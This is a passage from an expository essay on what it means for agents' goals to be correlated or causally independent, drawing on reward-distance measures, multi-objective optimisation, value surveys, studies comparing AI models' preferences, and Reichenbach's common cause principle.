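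Later measures take more account of the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's correction for shaping evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the learned rewards are inaccurate. Its own measure, DARD, uses the environment's dynamics, which are the probabilities that an action taken in one state leads to another.

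*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further and defines a family of distances that ignore potential shaping, scale, and how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action if the average is the same. For example, if an action amounts to tossing a fair coin, a reward of 1 for either result is equivalent to a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. This would not hold if the coin were biased, so two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and not in another. EPIC was designed not to depend on the dynamics, and it treats these two rewards as different.

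A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward instead of the other, as a fraction of the gap in total reward between the best and worst policies. EPIC's limit scales with the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the agent's choices make little difference. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC measure closest in form to them.

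The STARC guarantee contains a constant that can differ between environments, so a small STARC distance does not ensure a small loss. If the 100 outcomes are the only options in an environment, the two agents are 0.34 apart by one standard STARC metric, on a scale where opposite goals are 2 apart. With a million outcomes, they would be about 0.0035 apart. In both cases, the first agent's choice leaves the second as badly off as it could be.

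Estimating the distance between rewards from samples adds further error. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it at 0.90, though the true distance was 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. The estimates ranked the three correctly, but their values were unreliable. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards from a small sample of the possible transitions. EPIC, DARD and STARC remain the usual distance measures, and the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents all three.

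### Conflict, harmony and independence between objectives

Engineers who optimise a design for several objectives at once, such as cost and strength, have their own terms for these relations. In *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, Purshouse and Fleming (2003) define two objectives as in conflict if a change that improves one makes the other worse, and in harmony if the change improves both. They add that the same two objectives can have both relations in a single problem.

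Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues, in *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*, formally define conflict and harmony between two objectives by comparing outcomes two at a time. There is evidence of conflict if some outcome is better than another on one objective and worse on the other, and total conflict if this holds for every pair of outcomes. Evidence of harmony and total harmony are defined in the same way, except that one outcome must be better on both objectives. Purshouse and Fleming classify conflict and harmony as the two kinds of dependence, and independence as the alternative to both.

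In the steel example, the single stock of 100 produces total conflict, and the equally shared stock produces total harmony. With separate supplies, one pair of outcomes shows harmony and one shows conflict. Outcome (100, 100) is better for both agents than (0, 0), while one agent does better under (100, 0) and the other under (0, 100). In each of the remaining four pairs, both outcomes have the same amount of one product.

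If two agents' utilities are statistically independent and both vary, the agents must disagree over some pairs of outcomes and agree over others, because every combination of a high or low value of one utility with a high or low value of the other has some probability. Finding outcomes over which two agents disagree is therefore no evidence that their goals are statistically dependent. It matters whether they disagree over more pairs than they agree over, which Kendall's correlation measures.

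Kendall's correlation also handles curved relationships better than Pearson's. Chugh and colleagues constructed two objectives in total conflict whose graph is a curve. Kendall's correlation was −1, the correct value, but Pearson's was only −0.91. However, Kendall's correlation doesn't take into account how much better one outcome is than another, which an agent's preferences over lotteries do reveal.

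Neither measure detects a relation that changes from one region to another. In *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps to Visualise and Analyse Relationships*, Lankaites Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin show two objectives that conflict over the lower half of one objective's range and are in harmony over the upper half. The overall Kendall correlation between them suggests independence, much as it would for the dial.

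They also give 19 possible solutions to a problem with three objectives, each scored up to 100. The correlations between pairs of objectives are weak (−0.30, −0.33 and −0.33), but no solution scores above 50 on all three. This resembles the case of the three agents that could share steel in pairs but not all together. Pairwise statistics would be a poor way to discover this kind of conflict.

### Which distribution is the right one?

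The two machines described earlier can each make up to 1,000 items, but they share only enough steel for 1,999. If all the possible outcomes are equally likely, the correlation between their outputs is about −0.000003. If the machines always use up the steel, the only possible outcomes are 1,000 of one product and 999 of the other, and the correlation is −1. Both figures are correct. The correlation can be −1 when only a single item is in dispute because correlation adjusts for the spread of the utilities, so it does not measure how much is at stake.

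The choice of distribution should depend on how the correlation will be used. An insurer that covered both factories, for example, would want to know whether events outside the agents' control, such as a strike at the steelworks, tend to hurt both agents. It should use the probabilities of those events. But a low correlation across chance events is weak evidence about what happens once one of the agents starts choosing.

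A second candidate is the set of outcomes that the agents could reach, including some they would not currently choose. Gleave and colleagues illustrate why these matter with a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. Both choose A, but if A becomes unavailable, the agent chooses C, the user's last choice. The example favours a broad distribution, but not one that puts most of its probability on impossible events. Gleave and colleagues recommend wide coverage of plausible transitions. Their mixture of expert and random movement worked because it got around the wall and also strayed from the direct route.

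*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses a narrower distribution. It tested methods that repeatedly revise a reward function, and measured the EPIC distance from each method's best reward to a reference reward. The transitions came from competent policies, so the distances reflect the states that a successful agent visits. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark performance was −0.08 across one set of simulated control tasks and 0.08 across another, though it reached −0.4 and 0.4 on individual tasks. The narrow coverage may partly explain the weak overall correlation, since it hid the fault in Mirage. A reward function can also differ a good deal from the reference and still train an agent to do the task.

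The remaining option is to measure the correlation over the outcomes that the agents would choose. In the example with 100 outcomes, suppose that outcome 100 becomes more likely while the other 99 remain equally likely. The correlation falls from 0.94 to 0 when outcome 100 has a probability of about 0.33, and to −0.21 when it has a probability of 0.5. Once the first agent is certain to choose outcome 100, the correlation is undefined because nothing varies. At that point it is better to measure directly how much the second agent loses, as the best-response distance does.

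If the agents choose together, they might settle only on Pareto-optimal outcomes, those for which no available alternative is better for one agent and at least as good for the other. When two such outcomes differ in utility for either agent, one must be better for the first agent and worse for the second. The two goals therefore conflict completely across Pareto-optimal outcomes with different utilities, even if they are almost uncorrelated across all possible outcomes. The number of Pareto-optimal outcomes does vary with the correlation. In test problems with three objectives, *Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) found fewer Pareto-optimal solutions as the correlation between the objectives rose from −0.4 to 0 and then to 0.4, so uncorrelated objectives still left trade-offs to settle.

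## Statistical independence across a population of agents

Statistical independence can concern which agents have which goals, as well as how well agents do across outcomes. Two goals are independent within agents if having one makes an agent neither more nor less likely to have the other. Goals are independent between agents if knowing one agent's goal does not help to predict its partner's.

Suppose that of 100 machines, 40 want paperclips and 50 want staples. A machine can want both or neither. The two goals are independent within agents if exactly 20 machines want both, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Half of the machines that want paperclips then also want staples, as do half of the rest. If 35 machines wanted both, then 35 of the 40 machines that want paperclips would also want staples, compared with only 15 of the other 60.

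The second question is about pairs. Suppose each factory has two machines, A and B. Their goals are independent between agents if

P(A wants paperclips and B wants paperclips) = P(A wants paperclips) × P(B wants paperclips)

and the same holds for every other combination of a goal of A's with a goal of B's.

The correlation between two goals within agents does not determine how goals are correlated between agents. Suppose half of all machines want only paperclips and the other half want only staples. Within agents, the correlation between wanting paperclips and wanting staples is −1. Now suppose each factory buys two machines, A and B. The correlation between A wanting paperclips and B wanting paperclips is 1 if every factory buys two of the same kind, −1 if every factory buys one of each, and 0 if factories choose at random from a very large stock.

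### Choosing a population

Neither kind of correlation is defined for the paperclip agent and the staple agent alone, because each quantity has only one value in a single pair. The two agents' utilities can still be correlated across outcomes. Someone who calls their goals uncorrelated in the population sense must be referring to a wider group, such as all pairs of machines that share a factory, or all pairs of AI models released in the same year.

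Whether two goals are statistically independent can depend on which group of agents is considered. Suppose one company builds only machines that want both paperclips and staples, and another builds only machines that want neither. Within each company, the machines' goals don't vary, so wanting paperclips and wanting staples are statistically independent. Across both companies, each goal predicts the other perfectly.

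Independence also depends on how one draws the pairs. Drawing each member of a pair independently from the whole population guarantees independence between agents, whatever goals the population contains. Drawing two different machines from a small population produces a slight negative correlation. If five out of ten machines want paperclips and the first one drawn does, only four of the remaining nine do. The correlation is −1/9, even though nobody has matched the machines.

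### Human values and the ranking artefact

How strongly agents hold a goal is harder to compare than whether they hold it. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so one agent's 5 for paperclips can't be compared with another's 3, and doubling one agent's numbers could change a correlation across the population. Psychologists who study human values have a similar problem, and one solution is to have everyone rank the same list of values.

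WordDisk's *Rokeach Value Survey* describes a survey developed by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, in which people rank 18 terminal values and then 18 instrumental values by their importance as guiding principles in life. Rokeach's terminal values are end-states of existence and his instrumental values are ways of behaving, so his distinction is close but not identical to the one between terminal and instrumental goals.

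Ranking gives everyone a common scale, but it also forces the correlations to be negative on average. Everyone assigns the ranks 1 to 18, which add up to 171, so moving one value up the list must move at least one other down. With only two values on the list, the correlation between their ranks would be −1. For *k* values, the total of the ranks has a variance of zero, and the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances:

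0 = *k* × (average variance) + *k*(*k* − 1) × (average covariance)

When people rank *k* values and the ranks of all the values vary equally, the average correlation between the ranks is −1/(*k* − 1). *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* (Merk, Schlotz and Falter, 2017) gives this formula and lists Rokeach's survey among the affected instruments. For Rokeach's 18 terminal values, the average is −1/17, or about −0.06. The ranks would have this average correlation even if people's terminal values were unrelated, so −0.06 is a better baseline than zero.

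Correlations between particular pairs of values can be distorted even when the average correlation is close to zero. Clemans (1966), in *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*, took six test scores from 129 students at the University of Washington and calculated how the correlations would change if one standardised the scores and then shifted each student's so that they added up to the same total. Before the shift, only one of the 15 correlations was negative. Afterwards 11 were, and the average was about −0.2, as the formula predicts for six scores. The correlation between vocabulary and mathematics went from 0.34 to −0.44. Students with larger vocabularies still tended to be better at mathematics, but the shifted scores no longer contained any information about who did well overall.

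Rating each value separately can cause the opposite problem. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a methodological report for the US General Social Survey, points out that some people rate most things as desirable and others do not, which makes the ratings correlate positively. Some researchers correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Each person's corrected ratings then add up to zero, which brings back the negative correlations that ranking produces.

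The size of the artefact varies in practice. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples with matched personality tests of both kinds, found meaningfully lower correlations between traits when people had to choose between statements than when they rated each one separately. Tests differed considerably in how much their scores depended on one another.

Research on human values also shows what a structure of associated goals looks like. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, and Borg and Bardi describe how the correlations between them typically form a circle:

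power – achievement – hedonism – stimulation – self-direction – universalism – benevolence – tradition – conformity – security – (power)

Neighbouring values tend to occur together in the same people, and values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, occur together least. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi et al., 2026) summarises the theory's two broader contrasts, between self-enhancement and self-transcendence and between openness to change and conservation. If a stranger cares a great deal about tradition, that is therefore some reason to expect them to care about conformity too, and to care less than most people about hedonism.

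If people ranked Schwartz's ten values, the average correlation between two values would be about −0.11, so a correlation of that size would not be evidence that two values are in tension. The order of the values around Schwartz's circle is more informative than the sign of any one correlation. The structure of Rokeach's values is less settled. According to WordDisk, researchers have tried to reduce them to a smaller set of underlying factors, without consistent success.

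### Alike without correlating

Agents can have very similar goals without any statistical dependence between them. If every agent in a population wants paperclips, the probability that two partners both want them is 1, which equals the product of their individual probabilities (1 × 1), so the goals are independent by definition. Learning one partner's goal doesn't help predict the other's, which was already certain.

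The same is true of graded goals. Suppose each agent's utility for an outcome is the population's average utility for that outcome plus a personal deviation, and that different agents' deviations are unrelated. If the averages have a variance of 9 across outcomes and the deviations have a variance of 1, any two agents' utilities will correlate at about 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 across outcomes. But learning that one agent likes parrots more than the average agent does gives no reason to expect that another agent does too.

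Chen and colleagues found a shared average of this kind in three AI models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They gave the models 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, each with two options. They had GPT-4o label the main value behind each option, then grouped the labels into four broad values. All three models were least likely to choose options that reflected benevolence and connection. This is evidence that the models are alike in one respect, but it can't show whether a model that cares unusually little about connection tends to have a partner that does too. Testing that would require models that differ in how much they care about connection, and a way of pairing them.

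### Similarity between AI models

Mazeika and colleagues also measured how similar language models are to one another, using the utilities fitted to their forced choices between 500 outcomes. Of the 23 models, 18 were open-source and five were proprietary. The fitted utility of each outcome is a normal distribution rather than a single number, which allows for a model that does not always make the same choice. Mazeika and colleagues then compared models by cosine similarity. If *u* and *v* are two models' lists of average utilities, this is

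cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ*uv* / √(Σ*u*² × Σ*v*²)

where each sum runs over all the outcomes. When each list averages zero, the formula gives the ordinary correlation across outcomes, with every outcome counting equally.

Models' utilities became substantially more similar as their scores rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge used as a measure of scale. The differences in utility between each model and the four closest to it in MMLU score also shrank as scores rose. The trend held across different families of models. The researchers suggest overlapping training data as a cause, but only as a hypothesis.

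Some of the rise in measured similarity could come from larger models answering more consistently, rather than from their preferences being more similar. The smaller models' less consistent answers probably made their fitted utilities noisier, and noise lowers correlations. Suppose two models' true preferences have a correlation of 0.9. If noise accounts for half the variance in each model's fitted utilities, the measured correlation will be about 0.45. If noise accounts for only 5%, it will be about 0.86, even though the true preferences are no more similar.

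The result also depends on the list of outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* notes that models converge on a broad order, with saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above going into debt. A list with many such contrasts will make any two models look similar. But Mazeika and colleagues also found clustering on more contentious matters. They measured models' preferences over 150 proposals for US policy and, for comparison, had a language model simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and other political entities. Most of the AI models were close together on the resulting map. That closeness is relative to American politicians, who disagree a good deal, and the simulated politicians may differ from the real ones.

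### Comparisons with doctors and survey respondents

Two 2026 studies compared models with people, and their results complicate the evidence for convergence. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 frontier models and 25 US physicians the same 50 clinical dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable recommendations that favoured different values. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which favours preventing harm, or to respect the patient's autonomy. Each physician answered once and each model ten times. The study then estimated how much weight each participant gave to autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

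The study measured the difference between two participants' weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical sets of weights. The average divergence was 0.0998 between pairs of models and 0.1135 between pairs of physicians. The difference was −0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.064 to 0.040), so the study provides no evidence that the models were less diverse than the physicians, but it doesn't establish that they were equally diverse.

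Eight of the 12 models were also no further from the physicians' pooled weights than some individual physicians were. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the pooled physicians.

These profiles are fairly rough. When other physicians relabelled which values each recommendation favoured, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and two kept the same order of all four. The ranking artefact is also much larger here than in Rokeach's survey. The four weights add up to 100%, so if they vary equally across participants, their average correlation must be −1/3. A negative correlation between the weights on autonomy and justice would therefore be weak evidence that participants who care about one tend not to care about the other. Setting each model's average utility to zero in Mazeika and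 colleagues' study would force an average correlation between outcomes of only about −1/499.

Users may not encounter the diversity that exists among models. Chandak and colleagues point out that a patient deals with whichever model is available. Suppose 12 models each handle a twelfth of all consultations. Two patients chosen at random then have about an 8% chance of getting the same model. If one model handles 80% and the others share the rest equally, the chance is about 64%. The similarity between two randomly chosen members of a population can therefore depend greatly on whether the population counts each model once or counts each consultation. The models were also far more consistent across repeated runs than the physicians were with one another. Of the 12 models, 11 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases.

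*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and scored the answers on Schwartz's ten values. They scored about 95,000 people on the same values, using their answers to the World Values Survey. On a two-dimensional map of the results, the models form clusters at the edge of the human population. Among the selected models for which the paper gives figures, the average distance from the human mean was 0.984 for proprietary models and 0.752 for open-source ones. The average distance between people was 0.527.

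Models that are far from the human mean can also be far from one another. Two models that are each 1 unit from the mean would be 2 units apart if they were on opposite sides of it. Among proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human mean and Doubao 1.5 was 0.536, so the two must be at least 0.969 apart, nearly twice the average distance between people. Zhang and colleagues describe the proprietary models as the more tightly clustered group, but among the selected models, distances from the human mean varied more widely for proprietary models (0.536 to 1.505) than for open-source ones (0.410 to 1.146).

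The paper's dispersion figures, which average 0.159 for the proprietary models and 0.110 for the open-source ones, measure how much a single model's answers vary, not how much models differ from each other. Zhang and colleagues also report that successive versions in the same family have different value profiles, so a population of model families is not interchangeable with a population of model versions.

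### One model in several contexts

It is unclear whether each model should count as one agent. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested five models in five contexts: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The models made more than 1.2 million choices, comparing pairs of countries on traits such as beauty and democracy, and comparing 50 outcomes, including deaths averted, sums of money and changes to an AI system.

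A model's rankings of the 50 outcomes in two different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. But on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The high overall correlation mostly reflects the large differences between kinds of outcome, such as a nuclear war and a gift of one dollar. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation between a model's two least similar contexts averaged 0.71.

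The rates at which models traded one outcome against another changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of utilities across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

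One response is to treat each combination of model and context as a separate agent, which would make 25 agents instead of five. Context could then create a correlation between agents. Relative to their own averages, all five models ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video script and Global North countries higher when answering the bare question. If partners always worked in the same context and contexts varied from pair to pair, one partner's ranking would help predict the other's, even if the models' general preferences were unrelated. An evaluation that used only the bare question would not detect this correlation.

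### How much agreement to expect

Saying that agents agree more than they would if they were independent requires a null model, an assumed baseline for how much independent agents would agree. Research on AI models' answers to test questions shows how much the choice of null model matters. A simple one uses only accuracy. If two models answer correctly with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their successes are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

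*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Under the simple null model, two models that are each right 80% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are easy, both models might get all of those right and each get 60% of the hard ones right, independently of the other. Each model would still be right on 80% of all questions, but they would agree on all the easy ones and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. Under the simple null model, the extra eight percentage points would count as evidence of dependence, although the models share only the set of questions.

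Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested the effect of this on two large sets of results. One covers 72 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the other 451 models and 11,994 harder questions. They used a method from educational testing, item response theory, in which the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right is

P(correct) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

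Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how strongly ability affects success on it. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. For each answer, they subtracted the predicted probability from the actual result (1 or 0), then correlated what was left over between models.

Assuming that every question was equally difficult left strongly positive correlations, as did null models from two earlier studies. Letting difficulty vary made the leftover correlations much smaller in both sets, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Much of the apparent excess agreement came from models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing on the same hard ones.

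A second experiment makes this harder to interpret. Jo and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the OpenAI models from the first set. The correlations were indistinguishable from noise, although one might expect them to be especially strong because these models probably have similar designs and training. The correlations between the OpenAI models reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

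This happens because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If a group of similar models all fail a question, the method can't distinguish a hard question from a weakness the models share, so it treats the question as very hard. If other models get the question right, that is evidence of a shared weakness. Jo and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained 40 random forests, a type of prediction program, to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The forests seemed uncorrelated until the analysis included other types of program.

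There are two possible explanations for the small correlations among the 72 models. Difficulty may account for their agreement, or the models may be so alike that the estimates of difficulty have absorbed their shared weaknesses. Jo and colleagues could not determine which is right, but the 451 models were more informative. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability, these models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to the models' developers than to the subjects the models were good at. The researchers conclude that these models have some dependence that difficulty does not explain.

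No amount of data would remove the need to choose a null model. Jo and colleagues prove that for any joint distribution of right and wrong answers from *m* models, some hidden variable makes the models' answers independent once its value is known. This variable can be the type of question, with one type for each of the 2ᵐ possible patterns of right and wrong answers. Once the type is known, whether each model is right is certain, so one model's answer gives no further information about another's. Even two copies of the same model are independent by this standard once the questions are divided into those both get right and those both get wrong.

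A second theorem covers the intermediate cases. It shows that if a series of increasingly flexible null models can match the data arbitrarily closely, the average leftover covariance between any two of the evaluated models tends to zero. In both sets of results, the correlations shrank towards zero as Jo and colleagues allowed for more kinds of ability. They therefore recommend deciding on theoretical grounds what a null model may explain, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

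### From answers to values

These results are about correct answers, but preferences probably raise the same problem, because an outcome's general appeal would affect agreement between models as a question's difficulty does. Nearly any model will prefer a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a nuclear war, so two models sharing this preference is very weak evidence of a special connection between them. Suppose two models choose between pairs of outcomes. In half the pairs, one option is obviously better and both models choose it. In the other half, each model picks at random. They will agree on 75% of the pairs on average, whereas a null model that ignored general appeal would predict 50%.

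One obvious remedy, subtracting each outcome's average utility across all the models and correlating what remains, creates a version of the ranking artefact in which models take the place of values. The deviations from the average add up to zero for each outcome, so if *m* models' deviations vary equally, their average correlation must be −1/(*m* − 1), or about −0.05 for 23 models. This average would be the same whether the models were nearly identical or had nothing in common.

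Using the human average as the baseline avoids this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most of the selected proprietary models were closest to the same human type, a rare one with high scores for stimulation, power and self-direction. If these models deviate from the human mean in similar directions, those deviations would correlate positively, while their deviations from their own mean would correlate slightly negatively on average. Jo and colleagues note that a human baseline also has a drawback, because it requires choosing which humans to use and what counts as human diversity.

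The right baseline depends on what one wants to predict. To predict whether two models would vote for the same outcome, one should keep the outcomes' general appeal in the comparison, because it affects both votes. If one already knows what models generally prefer and wants to know whether one model's unusual preferences help predict another's, one should remove that general appeal.

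## Causal independence: no shared origin

Causal independence concerns how agents came to have their goals. Two agents' goals are causally independent if neither goal influenced the other and no common cause of a stated kind influenced both. It helps to draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let *A* stand for the first agent's having its goal, *B* for the second agent's having its goal, and *C* for anything else. The goals are not independent if the diagram contains any of these:

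- *A* → *B*, where the first agent's goal influenced the second's, directly or through intermediate steps;
- *B* → *A*, where the influence ran the other way;
- *A* ← *C* → *B*, where something else influenced both.

A shared effect does not make two goals causally dependent. If both machines use up the same steel, both goals affect how much steel is left (*A* → *C* ← *B*), but the steel did not give either machine its goal.

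A common cause must also influence the goals, not just the agents. One power station may keep both machines running, but it is not a common cause of their goals if they would have had those goals on any other electricity supply. A rough test is to imagine changing the supposed cause and ask whether both goals might then have been different.

### Naming the source

Without the words "of a stated kind", almost no two agents would count as causally independent. Suppose two companies that have never heard of each other build the paperclip agent and the staple agent. Both goals still depend on the invention of paper, since nobody would have wanted either product without it. So a claim of causal independence is informative only if it names the source the agents are said not to share.

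For AI systems, there are at least six distinct sources. The first is the initial weights, the random values of a neural network's adjustable parameters before training.

| Source | A pair of agents that it links |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | Two models start from the same random numbers and train on different text |
| Training text | Two models start from different random numbers and train on the same web pages |
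| Human raters | Two companies hire the same people to score their models' answers |
| A written specification | A developer trains two models to follow the same document about how they should behave |
| Another model's outputs | One model trains on the other's answers, or both train on a third model's |
| Contact after deployment | Two agents exchange messages, and one changes its goal as a result |

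The first four are possible common causes. Training on another model's outputs creates a direct arrow from teacher to student, and two students of the same teacher have a common cause. Contact between agents can create arrows in both directions, so two agents' goals may be independent on the day the agents are released but not a month later. The diagram can show this without a loop if each agent's goal has a separate node for each day.

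The sources also overlap. Two companies may use different raters but give them the same instructions, which are then the common cause. If one model's answers end up on web pages that another company collects for training, the first model can influence the second through that text.

Two goals can have a common cause without being similar. For example, if one office-supplies company built two machines, its catalogue influenced both machines' goals, even if those goals differ. A shared source also does not necessarily influence every goal. If two models trained on the same million books are both fond of parrots, the books are a common cause of that fondness only if something in them influenced how both models feel about parrots.

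Linguists have to be similarly specific about common descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the example of English words that begin with *f* and whose Spanish counterparts begin with *p*, such as "father" and *padre*. The common cause of this pattern is a consonant in Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of both languages, not the whole language.

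### Reichenbach's common cause principle

When there is no good record of how agents got their goals, one might try to infer a shared origin from a correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated a principle for such inferences in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death. If two events occur together more often than they would if they were statistically independent, and neither causes the other, then they have an earlier common cause. The common cause makes each event more likely, and it "screens off" one from the other:

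P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*)

The vertical bar means "given that". The same equation must hold when *C* is absent. Once we know whether the common cause occurred, learning whether one event occurred doesn't change the probability of the other.

Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not. Each actor is then ill on 17% of nights, and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent.

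Learning that the leading lady is ill raises the probability that the leading man is ill from 0.17 to about 0.43. But if we already know that the food was tainted, the probability is 0.8 whether or not she is ill.

The principle does not establish what happened on a particular night. When both actors are ill, there is still about a 12% chance that they fell ill separately, without the food being tainted. Similarly, a correlation between partners' goals across many pairs of machines may show that some pairs have a common source, without showing that a particular pair does.

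A pair can also have a shared origin without any correlation. The encyclopedia traces British fish and chips and Japanese tempura to a Moorish dish of battered fish from the Iberian Peninsula. Sephardic Jews took the recipe to Britain, and Portuguese traders took it to Japan. The evidence is historical, and there is no obvious population of Britains and Japans across which to calculate a correlation. Training records can likewise provide evidence of a shared origin for two AI agents.

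If there are two common causes, controlling for one of them leaves the correlation due to the other. For example, if some pairs of models share training text and some share raters, comparing only pairs that trained on the same text would not remove a correlation that the raters produced.

Screening off is also weaker evidence of a cause than it may appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that not every common cause screens off its effects, and not everything that screens off a correlation is a common cause. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* describes a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that any classical probability model can be extended to include events that screen off any finite set of its correlations, though these events may have no physical meaning. Jo and colleagues' theorem that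 hidden variables can make any set of models look independent has a similar consequence.

### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

The best-known objection to Reichenbach's principle comes from Sober (2001), in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices*. Suppose that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain both rise over eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
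|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Both quantities are above their averages in years 5 to 8 and below them in years 1 to 4. In a randomly chosen year, each is therefore above average with probability 1/2, and both are above average with probability 1/2, rather than the 1/4 expected if they were statistically independent. The correlation between the two rows is about 0.99. But the sea and the price of bread plausibly rose for unrelated reasons.

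One reply is that these figures do not show the kind of correlation the principle covers. According to San Pedro, Kevin Hoover distinguishes associations in a sample from correlations in the probability model that describes the system. A high sea level one year makes a high level the next year likely, so the years are not independent draws and the frequencies may not estimate any stable probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this defence may exclude too much. Illnesses often last more than a day, so successive nights in the theatre are not independent draws either.

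Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine. It arises from mixing two populations, like the correlation across the two companies whose machines wanted both products or neither. Sea levels and bread prices are both low in the early years and both high in the late years. San Pedro shows that "the year is later than average" screens off the correlation completely, since in late years both quantities are certain to be above average. But it is hard to see how the date could make bread expensive. San Pedro concludes that the correlation comes only from the way the data depend on time, and so may not need a causal explanation. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with attempts to show that it makes no practical difference.

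Whichever reply is best, the example shows that comparing AI models over time can mislead. If one company's machines value paperclips slightly more each year, and another's value staples slightly more each year, the two trends will correlate strongly even if the companies share no relevant source.

Sober recommends relying on the Likelihood Principle instead, under which evidence favours the hypothesis that makes that evidence more probable. Two rising trends will almost inevitably be strongly correlated even if they are unrelated. A common cause might make the correlation about as probable, so the correlation does little to distinguish the two explanations. An odd shared detail would be more informative, such as both companies' machines suddenly ceasing to care about their products in the same week. A shared software update would make this far more probable than two separate histories would.

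### Similar pressures and separate histories

Biologists distinguish homology, similarity inherited from a common ancestor, from homoplasy, similarity that arose separately. The wings of bats and birds are a standard example of homoplasy, because flight evolved separately in the two groups. Sober argues that these concepts also defeat a weaker version of Reichenbach's principle, designed to avoid the example of bread and sea levels.

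Anthropologists face the same choice of explanations. *Boas on the Limitations of the Comparative Method* describes ideas and inventions found among many different peoples, including the bow and the belief in a future life. When distant peoples share such a trait, Boas writes, the presumption is that it arose independently.

Conversely, things with a common origin need not be alike. The Latin *duo* and the Armenian *erku* both mean "two". The sounds *du* and *erk* are very different, but they correspond in a regular way, which is evidence that the languages have a common ancestor. Similarity between two agents' goals is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared origin.

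It is less clear whether similar pressures count as a shared origin. Suppose two towns have separate markets for machines. Buyers in each town reject machines that injure workers, and manufacturers copy the designs that sell. Over time, the machines in both towns might come to value workers' safety for its own sake. If the buyers in one town had been less careful, only that town's machines would have been different. The machines' goals in the two towns are therefore causally independent with respect to buyers, although the buyers in both towns wanted the same thing.

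If a single inspector licensed the machines in both towns, a change in the inspector's standards could have changed both sets of goals, so the inspector would be a common cause. A test that two AI companies both use to decide which models to release could also be a common cause. Similar pressures from two separate inspectors or tests, each acting on only one agent, would not make either one a common cause.

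The buyers in both towns dislike injuries because they are human, so human nature is a common cause of their dislike. That matters if the question is whether an agent with no human influence would have the same goal, but not if the question is whether reforming one town's market would change the other town's machines.

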